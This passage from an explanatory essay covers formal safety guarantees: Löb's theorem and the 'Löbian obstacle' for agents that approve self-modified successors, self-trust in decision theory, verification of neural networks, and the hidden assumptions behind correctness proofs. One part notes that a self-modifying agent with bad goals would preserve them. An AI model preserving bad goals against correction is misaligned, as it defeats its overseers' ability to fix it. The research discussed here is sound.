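Suppose each version opens the valve only when it has found a proof, in a formal system T, that opening it at that moment is safe. The second version would do the same but find proofs faster. Before approving it, the first version must prove in T that the second will open the valve only when that is safe. It can easily prove that the second version will open the valve only when T proves that this is safe. To get from there to actual safety, it needs the following statement for every moment, where φ stands for "opening the valve at this moment is safe":

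if T proves φ, then φ

Anyone who trusts a formal system T accepts that if T proves a statement φ, then φ is true. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional about its own proofs only for those statements φ that it can prove. In *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster describe the result as a strengthening of Gödel's theorem that such a system can't prove its own consistency. Gödel's theorem is the case in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

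Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". If we add to T the assumption that φ is false, the enlarged system proves that T doesn't prove φ. That is equivalent to the enlarged system being consistent, so the system proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. Since assuming that φ is false leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

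The first version can therefore approve the second only if T proves that opening the valve is safe at every moment, which would make a controller unnecessary. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. It revives the objection that a guarantee requires foreseeing every case, because a version confined to T can approve its successor's decisions only where T already proves each one safe.

Designers can avoid the obstacle by requiring the program to prove less. The first version can prove that the second acts only on proofs in T just by inspecting the code. People who trust T can then conclude for themselves that every version is safe. Under this approach, however, no version can move to a more powerful system than T, because it couldn't justify the change.

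*escaping the loebian obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, takes a more relaxed view, arguing that an agent reasoning in a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that its conclusions are true, and that this belief extends to other agents' proofs. This is right about finished proofs, which an agent can check and accept whoever found them. But the first version of a program has to approve the second before the second has proved anything. For the belief to help, it must become a premise of the approval, and the second version will need the same premise to approve the third. If a system includes the axiom that everything it proves is true, then by Löb's theorem it proves every statement, including false ones.

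### Partial ways round it

In the paper that the *Tiling Agents* post introduced, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff look for weaker forms of trust that don't have this effect. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves successors built on the same pattern, like identical tiles repeated across a floor.

One approach uses a sequence of formal systems. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. No system includes this assumption about itself, so there is no contradiction. But each successor has a weaker logic than the one before, and the hundredth, which reasons in T₀, can't approve any successor.

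Another method, due to Benja Fallenstein, lets all the versions use the same system. The system includes a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and the goal is now to avoid harm for the next κ steps. If a successor proves that its action avoids harm for κ steps, its predecessor may conclude only that it avoids harm for κ − 1 steps. That is enough, because the predecessor's own step comes first and brings the total to κ. The number drops by 1 each time one version trusts the next, so the trust can't be circular. Since the proof doesn't depend on the value of κ, it is correct for every value.

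According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the strongest such repairs lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. For example, an agent that must press a button at some point proves that its successor will make sure it gets pressed, so it leaves the button alone. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. Procrastination defeats goals that require something to happen eventually. A prohibition, such as keeping a valve shut, is less vulnerable because any violation would have to happen at some definite step.

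Other results depend on the agent's environment. An earlier proof showed that certain agents can approve similar successors in environments about which they can prove some basic facts. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on it by showing that one class of environments, described by cause-and-effect diagrams with a particular structure, meets this requirement.

### Whether anyone needs such proofs

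Many readers of the 2013 paper doubted that it mattered for real AI. In the discussion below the post, one critic wrote that a self-improving AI might just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring. He thought the paper's model might be one of ten billion equally plausible models. Yudkowsky answered that the paper was meant as a starting point, not a design. He said he would welcome a proof that one economy could build another while preserving certain prices, because it would also show what a lasting guarantee can look like.

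Others objected that proof was neither necessary nor feasible. People make plans that rely on their own future judgement without worrying about Löb's theorem, and all learning is a kind of self-modification, yet existing programs learn without proofs. Engineers also routinely verify programs despite Rice's theorem, so logical limits don't necessarily matter in practice.

Engineers get round Rice's theorem by choosing programs they can follow step by step, as we followed the multiplication loop, but nobody can follow in advance the steps of a successor much more capable than its designer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, made this limit a principle. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Nate Soares, an agent has to reason about smarter successors abstractly, because if it could predict their actions in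 detail, it would already be as smart as they are. Similarly, we can expect a strong chess player to win even if we can't predict her moves. MIRI named this abstract reasoning "Vingean reflection".

The critics have a good case on the main point, though. MIRI itself thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended the proof-based model as the best one available for studying abstract reasoning. The Löbian obstacle is a theorem about agents that act only on proofs in a fixed system, so it doesn't show whether other agents face the same difficulty.

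### Agents that weigh probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation to study agents that choose whatever they expect to turn out best. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if, given the chance, the agent wouldn't prefer to modify that self.

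Demski and colleagues work with updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. One version of the theory chooses responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. If the agent's reward depends only on what it does and not on how its code is written, the proof that this agent never prefers to modify itself takes a few lines. For any plan that involves rewriting itself, there is an equally good plan that produces the same behaviour without rewriting. But they find the result unsatisfying because the agent has already decided everything, so it isn't trusting a later self whose choices it doesn't know.

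The other version decides one case at a time, so the agent can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it has to choose between a red and a green button on two occasions, and we erase its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, so any theorem about it has to exclude situations like this.

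Demski and colleagues prove that this agent sees no advantage in modifying itself, even when it knows only the rule by which it will decide later and not which action the rule will select. The theorem requires strong assumptions, however. Each modification may change only one response and may not lead to further modifications, and the agent must value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice would be. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it comes close to violating the principle that a successor's actions are unpredictable.

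Even without these restrictions, such a theorem would guarantee less than the induction about the valve. It shows that the agent, by its own beliefs and goals, doesn't expect to gain by changing itself. If its goals are bad, the agent will preserve those too. The theorem is useful mainly for finding designs that wouldn't last. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for researchers to join the project, says that the requirement rules out most existing decision theories, since agents that followed them would choose to become something else. It also concedes that the theory is far from giving advice that isn't obvious.

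Some of the remaining work is to replace perfect self-knowledge with something a learner could acquire. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes on the theorem, considers an agent that undervalues its later choice by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow as it passes through the proof, so a modification can look better than leaving the code alone by at most ε. For the agent to trust itself in the long run, learning would have to reduce ε to zero simultaneously for all the responses it might modify. Demski and colleagues expect that some limits on self-modification will remain even then. An agent that changes itself permanently can't learn from experience whether the change was good, because at any given time it has seen only some of the consequences.

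## Proofs about trained neural networks

People wrote Hedge's four steps and the valve program's rule for replacing itself, and the proofs about them start from those rules. A trained neural network follows a rule that nobody wrote, because a training program sets the parameters, the many adjustable numbers in the network's long calculation. It changes them little by little until the outputs fit a set of examples. The finished network is still an exactly defined mathematical function, so a proof can start from the parameters even if nobody knows why they have the values they do.

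### A network with two units

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, and outputs the sum z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which we can write as max(0, z). Here is a network with two such units, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ can be any numbers from 0 to 1:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose we want to prove that y is never more than 1. A tool that works with intervals finds that x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie in [−1, 1], so each unit's output lies in [0, 1] and y lies in [0, 2]. This proves y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1, because the tool doesn't record that the two units can't both be positive.

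We can repair this by splitting the inputs into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Every pair of inputs belongs to one of these cases, so y is always at most 1.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each unit is either on or off, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that is about 10⁹⁰.

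A better bound can make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. If we write z for x₁ − x₂, the inputs to the two units are z and −z, so

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The two lines keep track of z, so it cancels out when we add them.

Lines aren't always enough, however. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a similar network as an example:

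y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first unit passes it on unchanged. Replacing the second unit with its line gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which can be as large as 2.5, although y never exceeds 2. To prove y ≤ 2, we have to split only on the second unit, which gives two cases instead of four. If that unit is on, y = 2x₁, and if it is off, y = x₁ + x₂, neither of which can exceed 2.

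Most of the strongest verifiers first bound the output over the whole region of inputs. If the bound is too loose, they split the region or an undecided unit in two and bound each half. They repeat this until they prove the claim, find a counterexample or run out of time.

### Why some networks are hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an early verifier for ReLU networks and proved that deciding whether such a network can violate a property is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

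The pigeon puzzle shows why networks can be this hard. We can build a network with an input between 0 and 1 for each statement, such as 1A ("pigeon 1 is in hole A"), where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause "not 1A or not 3A", we add the unit max(0, 1A + 3A − 1), which outputs 1 if both statements are true and 0 if at most one is. For "1A or 1B or 1C", we add max(0, 1 − 1A − 1B − 1C). To discourage in-between values, for each input a we add a − max(0, 2a − 1), which is 0 only if a is 0 or 1.

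The network's output is the sum of these terms, none of which is ever negative, so it is 0 only if some arrangement of pigeons satisfies every clause. Proving that this network of 34 units always has an output above 0 therefore means proving that four pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only three. Other puzzles of this kind can be translated into networks in the same way, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

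### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers can handle many of the networks people train in practice, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of a yearly competition between verifiers. The main track had 3,373 claims about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the claims, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on five sets of claims.

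| Networks | Parameters | What each claim covers | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 | every state within fixed limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ViT (small image transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | the surroundings of one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (image recognition) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | the surroundings of one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
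| VGGNet16 (image recognition) | 138 million | the surroundings of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some claims about VGGNet16 allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed. The ViT networks are far smaller, but they contain operations that are hard to approximate with straight lines, and the people who chose the claims about them had removed the easy ones.

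These results deserve less trust than a proof in Lean. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 claims about the ViT networks, while the competition's winner reported 123. The competition accepts a reported proof unless some tool finds a counterexample, and the creators of this set had already removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may be correct, but its score isn't evidence enough to be sure. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

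Such a requirement would also help with verifiers written by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had the AI system Claude Code write one, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second, settling 3,108 claims and receiving no penalties for wrong answers, but nobody has proved the verifier itself correct.

### What "all inputs" often means

Most claims about image networks concern local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image it classifies correctly if it gives the same answer for every image that differs from the original by no more than a fixed amount at each pixel. If a verifier proves this, the network is certified as robust around that image.

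For the ViT networks, each colour value may change by up to 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An image has 3,072 colour values, so up to 3³⁰⁷² digital images (a number with 1,466 digits) are within this range of a single picture. The proof covers all of them, along with all the values between the steps.

But the proofs cover only pictures that somebody chose, 100 for each network in the ViT set, and small changes to them. Two photographs of the same cat, taken a second apart, usually differ by much more than one step at many points, so a proof about the first rarely covers the second. People therefore still have to list cases, in the form of test images, which general proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

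The same thing happens with language. One set in the competition concerns small networks that recognize when somebody is asking a chatbot whether it is human, or asking for medical advice. Each claim starts with generated rephrasings of a sentence, which another model turns into lists of 30 numbers. The claim is that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. α,β-CROWN proved 418 of these claims and refuted 662. A proof doesn't cover a rephrasing that nobody generated if its numbers fall outside the box.

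Researchers often summarize many local proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. One network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0 per cent. Certified accuracy suggests how often a proof will succeed for new images of the same kind, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular new image.

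A user can avoid relying on the list by running the verifier again whenever a new image arrives. That works if there is time, but with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 6.6 per cent of the attempts on this network ended without a result. A successful proof would also show only that small changes to the image don't affect the network's answer, which may still be wrong, such as labelling a cat as a dog.

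### Properties that hold over a whole region

ACAS Xu advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision with another aircraft. A prototype uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 units. The five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for each possible piece of advice. One property requires that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. This condition is defined by ranges of input values rather than by examples, and the property covers every combination of values within those ranges.

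When researchers first tried to verify the 186 claims about these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. Three tools in the 2026 competition settled all of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. For the 47 false claims, the tools found specific flight situations in which the network breaks the rule. A new set of 50 claims about the same system concerns monotonicity, the requirement that an output move in only one direction as an input rises. Four tools refuted all 50. Training doesn't ensure that a network behaves in the regular way people may expect.

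A single proof about a Cersyve network can cover a process of any length. Each Cersyve network combines a network that divides a machine's states into safe and unsafe ones with a model of how the machine moves. The verifier has to prove that every state in the safe set obeys the safety limits, and that one step from any state in the set stays in the set. Membership in the set is then an invariant, so a machine that starts there stays safe after any number of steps. So far, each state has consisted of only two to six numbers.

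Robustness around chosen examples can't simply be extended to all inputs. A network that gives more than one answer has to switch between them somewhere, and two almost identical inputs on either side of the switch will get different answers. Athavale and colleagues therefore use a property called global robustness, which requires the same answer for every pair of nearby inputs where the network is confident about both.

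Our first two-unit network shows how a proof about pairs of runs can work. If each input changes by at most 0.01 between runs, then x₁ − x₂ changes by at most 0.02. A ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so each unit changes by at most 0.02 and y by at most 0.04, whatever the starting inputs. A tool that analysed the two runs separately would find only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1. Athavale and colleagues track the difference between two runs through each layer in this way.

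Earlier tools for this property could handle about 15 ReLUs. The new tool handles networks with 500 units in a layer, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. Tools for local robustness can handle networks with many thousands of units, but they don't cover all inputs. At present, proofs that cover all inputs are limited to smaller networks.

### Turning a network into a program

All these methods treat a network as arithmetic. If researchers could identify the rule it has learned, they might be able to prove something about that rule instead. Max Tegmark, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Omohundro, describes a network that learned to add numbers. Researchers extracted what it had learned as a short Python program, then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training set. *Opening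 the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, takes this approach of turning trained networks into programs.

To see how such a proof can go beyond the training examples, suppose a network reads two binary numbers from right to left, one pair of digits at a time, and passes some internal values from each step to the next. Researchers notice that these values always lie close to one of two points. They label the points 0 and 1, record what happens for each label and pair of digits, and get a table with eight rows. It turns out to be the method children learn at school, in which the label is the digit to carry:

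```
total := a[i] + b[i] + carry
digit[i] := total mod 2
carry := total div 2
```

The invariant is that after i steps, the number formed by the digits written so far, plus carry × 2ⁱ, equals the sum of the numbers formed by the last i digits of a and b. It holds at the start, when everything is 0. Each step replaces the total with digit + 2 × carry, which has the same value, so the invariant still holds. The proof covers numbers of any length, even if the network was trained only on ten-digit numbers.

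We have proved only the program correct. The network might still make errors on longer numbers, for example if its internal values drift a little further from the two points at each step. It is safest to use the program and discard the network, whose role was then to find the program, as a language model might find a proof.

Someone who needs to keep the network could use a verifier to close the gap. She would draw a small region around each of the two points, then prove that the network writes the correct digit and moves to the correct region from any internal values in either region, for every pair of digits. With two regions and four pairs of digits, that takes eight proofs. By induction, these would show that the network adds numbers of any length correctly.

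Proofs about a network trained to add are possible because addition has a short program, but a network that recognizes cats may not contain any program much shorter than the network itself.

### Short proofs from partial understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues keep the network and use an incomplete understanding of it to shorten the proof. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a network's parameters carry out. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from different random starting points. Each transformer receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92 per cent of all such sequences.

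The researchers found that these models all work in much the same way. An attention head, a component of a transformer, takes a weighted average of information from the items in its input. In these models, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, then copies the number with the most weight.

A proof in this setting establishes a minimum for the model's accuracy over all inputs. A general argument shows that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model with this design, and running the calculation on a particular model then gives that model's minimum. Gonthier's proof about map configurations has the same two-part structure. Gross and colleagues created 102 versions of the calculation, which rely to different degrees on an understanding of how the model works.

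| Calculation | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the model's internal calculations | about 2 million | 70.2% |

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences, so running the model on all of them is feasible. This requires no understanding of the model, but the amount of computation grows more than 64-fold with each number added to the sequence. The second calculation checks only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This is enough because the head takes an average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't cause a larger error than the worst of them alone. Like the zero-one principle for sorting networks, this replaces a huge set of inputs with a much smaller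 one. The calculation takes about four million times less computation, but it leaves nearly 5 per cent of sequences without a proof.

The remaining loss comes from the proofs, since the models are the same in every row. The explanation "give more weight to larger numbers and copy" doesn't account for every parameter, so a proof has to allow for the largest error the unexplained remainder could cause. With a cruder bound on that error, one of the shortest calculations guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003 per cent for models that are almost always right.

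Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to larger models. Suppose 1,000 components each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 3. A proof that can't rule out all the errors pointing the same way has to allow for a total of 100.

They also found that a more faithful understanding of a model gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends the method as a test of explanations, since an account of a network that leads to a short proof with a tight bound is probably both accurate and simple.

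### Estimating without sampling

The nonprofit Alignment Research Center avoids the problem of worst-case errors by not seeking proofs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its parameters, without running it on any inputs.

We can try this by hand on the small network max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁). If both inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, then x₁ − x₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1/6. We treat this difference as if it followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance. Each unit's average is then the square root of the variance, divided by √(2π), or about 0.163, so the estimate for the whole network is 0.326. The true average is 1/3. Estimating it this accurately from random inputs would typically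 take nearly a thousand of them.

Wu and colleagues pass such summaries through the network layer by layer. They can also track further quantities, called cumulants, that describe how far the values depart from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computation limits, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy on sufficiently wide networks of a fixed depth with certain simple kinds of unit.

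Estimating an event's probability from a network's parameters has a greater advantage over testing when the event is rarer. A tester will most likely miss a disaster that occurs on one input in a billion, but a calculation from the parameters might still detect the risk. Wu and colleagues hope that developers could eventually use such estimates in training to make disasters much less likely.

This estimate covers inputs that nobody has tried or listed, but it isn't a guarantee. The theorem bounds the typical error over many networks with random parameters, so the estimate for a particular network could be far off. The networks are also untrained, and training creates structure that a bell curve may miss.

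### The distance to the largest models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how hard it is to apply these methods even to an old language model, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It aims to show that the model's choice of next word stays the same if the numbers representing its input change very slightly. Replacing even one word would normally change these numbers by much more.

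The method estimates how much the output could change and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54 per cent of the examples at one setting, but random tests and attacks showed that some certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 removed the errors that these tests had found and lowered the share of examples certified to 40 per cent. Since the tests determined the factor, the certificates are only as reliable as the tests.

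By 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. Researchers can't extend these proofs to language models because they lack an abstraction that stays precise through all the layers of a large model, or an explanation of the model complete enough that a proof would need few worst-case assumptions. The number of possible inputs is not the obstacle, because a proof needs only an exact definition of the input domain. GPT-2's can be written in one line, as sequences of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257.

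## What still has to be foreseen: the assumptions behind a proof

A proof about every sequence of tokens that GPT-2 can receive would still rely on assumptions, for example that the computer running GPT-2 does its arithmetic correctly. If an assumption is false, the real system may fail on an input that the theorem seemed to cover. This has happened to programs that people had proved correct.

### Binary search and the limits of machine arithmetic

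Binary search looks for a target item in a sorted list. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and compares the item halfway between them with the target. It then discards the half that can't contain the target and repeats with the other half. The invariant is that if the target is in the list, it is somewhere from low to high.

Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986) and then tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it contained a bug. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2025), a summary of his post, the version Bloch himself had written for Java's standard library had the same bug. It is in the line that finds the halfway position:

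```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

This is correct for ideal whole numbers, which have no upper limit, but Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647. If the list has 1.5 billion items and the wanted one is in the upper half, then after the first comparison low is 750,000,000 and high is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is too large to store, so the computer wraps it round to −2,044,967,297. Half of that is about minus one billion, and the list has no such position. A Java program then stops with an error, while a C program may read from an unrelated part of memory.

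The bug can appear only when the list has more than about 2³⁰ items, or roughly a billion. Few computers could store such a list in 1986, and tests on ordinary lists would not have revealed the bug.

Bentley had no need to think about lists of 7,919 items, and the program handles that length correctly. He presumably hadn't thought about lists of a billion items, but his proof covered them too. It failed for that length because of a single assumption, that low + high always fits in a machine integer. Dijkstra had written down the corresponding assumption for his remainder program.

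If we include Java's upper limit in the description of the machine, the proof fails. At the line above, we would have to show that low + high is at most 2,147,483,647, and nothing in the program implies this. We would find the bug without having to imagine a long list. The usual repair is to write low + (high − low)/2. Since 0 ≤ low ≤ high, every result in this calculation lies between 0 and high, so it fits.

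Somebody has to know that the machine's numbers are limited, but it is enough to know this once, for all programs and all inputs.

### A proof attempt that found a bug

TimSort is a sorting program that Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002 and that Java later adopted. In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to verify the Java version with a proof tool called KeY. They found that it could crash in a way its programmers hadn't foreseen.

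TimSort divides a list into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges them step by step. It keeps a record of the lengths of the runs it hasn't merged yet. Its programmers meant it to maintain the invariant that each length in the record is greater than the sum of the next two. The lengths would then increase so quickly towards the front of the record that even a huge list couldn't have many runs waiting. The programmers relied on this when they decided how much space to reserve for the record.

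Suppose the record is 120, 80, 25, 20, which satisfies the invariant, and the next run has length 30. Since 25 isn't greater than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of length 25 and 20. The record is now 120, 80, 45, 30. The program checks that 80 is greater than 45 + 30 and that 45 is greater than 30, then stops merging. But 120 isn't greater than 80 + 45, so the invariant is false at a place the program doesn't check.

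De Gouw and colleagues noticed this because they couldn't prove that merging preserves the invariant. Once they knew where the proof failed, they could construct a list of about 67 million items that made the record outgrow its space and crashed the program. Few testers would have tried such a list, since its runs have carefully chosen lengths. De Gouw and colleagues also proved that a version that checks one length further back never crashes in this way.

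### Bugs around a verified program

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that other researchers had verified. Each is a distributed system, a program that runs on several computers at once. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

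The bugs were all in places where the verified part met something else. They were in the specifications, the tools that built and checked the systems, and the "shim layer", which is unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate their work, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs.

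Fonseca and colleagues contrast this with unverified distributed systems, in which they did find known protocol bugs. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objects that verified systems should instead be compared with systems on which engineers had spent the same resources in other ways. This is a fair objection to the claim that proof is the best use of an engineer's time, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about where the remaining bugs were.

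A shim can break a guarantee if, for example, it cuts long messages short while the proof assumes that messages arrive whole. The people who wrote the proof didn't need to foresee each message, but they had to state correctly what the shim does to messages in general. So a test of the shim can find a bug even after a proof has covered every message the program could receive.

Mistakes in a specification are harder to notice, because the proof can still be correct. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the paper by Fonseca and colleagues, warns that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. One of its examples is whether a system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a customer asks a bank to transfer £10, receives no reply and sends the request again. If the specification allows the bank's computers to carry out both requests, a proof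 that they satisfy it doesn't protect her from paying twice.

A specification can look sensible and still be much too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A mistake in defining the input domain can be even worse. If someone accidentally requires the input to have more than ten items and fewer than five, no input qualifies, so every program satisfies the specification.

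People can catch such mistakes by testing the specification. For the sorting program, they could ask whether the specification allows [3, 1, 2] to produce an empty list, or try to prove that the output always has as many items as the input. Both methods depend on somebody thinking of a useful question. The objection to general guarantees is partly right here, because if nobody considers what should happen when a customer repeats a request, no proof about the program will make up for that.

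### The missile warning that came from the moon

On 5 October 1960, a newly installed American radar system at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers who met to assess the warning doubted it because international tension wasn't especially high and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

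In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argues that a proof of correctness relates a program to a model, and that no similar theory relates the model to the world. Every model is useful because it leaves things out. But a computer connected to a radar or a missile acts in the world, which includes the things its model omits.

Somebody could have proved that, for every possible sequence of echoes, the system raises the alarm exactly when the echoes have certain features. This theorem would have covered the echoes from the moon that night without anyone having to foresee them, and the system would have satisfied it. The designers' mistake was to assume that only missiles produce echoes with those features. They needed to foresee that something else in the sky could produce them too.

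In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued more generally that no proof can guarantee what will happen when a physical computer runs a program. He reasoned that we can prove theorems about an abstract machine because we define how it behaves, but we can only find out by observation whether a physical machine behaves the same way. His article angered many computer scientists, who thought it misrepresented what they were trying to do.

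Fetzer was right about physical machines. A memory chip, for instance, should keep what a program stores in it until the program changes it, but in 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program can flip bits in some chips just by reading neighbouring rows of memory very often. A proof that assumes reliable memory doesn't cover a computer attacked this way.

His argument also raises Sextus's objection that inference from observed cases is insecure, since engineers believe that a type of chip works because many chips have worked in many tests. A proof leaves this insecurity only in a few general claims about the machine. Engineers can test those claims separately and reuse the results for every program that runs on that machine.

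### A safe distance between two cars

The right assumptions are harder to state for traffic than for a memory chip. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, propose a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that test drives can't provide enough evidence of safety. A car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its decisions cause a death less than once in a billion hours. The paper also considers testing cars on a list meant to cover all possible driving scenarios, but argues that passing those is weak evidence about similar scenarios that aren't on the list.

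Their simplest rule applies when one car follows another in a single lane and neither drives backwards. The rear car should stay far enough behind to stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes. Let v be the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rule also needs four limits:

- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- a, the most it may accelerate during that time
- b, the least it brakes afterwards
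- B, the most the front car brakes

The smallest safe gap is then

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is the distance it needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerates at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². During the half-second, the rear car covers up to 15.4 metres and reaches up to 31.5 m/s. It then needs up to another 124.0 metres to stop, while the front car needs at least 56.3. The gap must therefore be at least about 83 metres.

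This one calculation covers every manoeuvre of the front car within the limits. The front car might brake gently, brake hard and then release the pedal, or speed up, but it will never cover less distance in a given time than if it brakes as hard as possible from the start. Similarly, a rear car that follows the rule never gets further than it does in the worst case. If the cars don't touch when both extremes occur together, they don't touch in any of the other cases.

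Induction extends the result to a whole journey. Whenever the gap falls below the safe minimum, the rear car has to respond within the time limit and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. No collision can happen during such an episode, and the gap is safe when the rear car next drives normally. The same argument then applies to every later episode.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The proof shows that cars obeying the model never collide along the lane, and it carries over to Python code derived from the model. The researchers used this code in simulations, along with monitors that check whether the simulated cars follow the model.

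### When the car ahead breaks the limits

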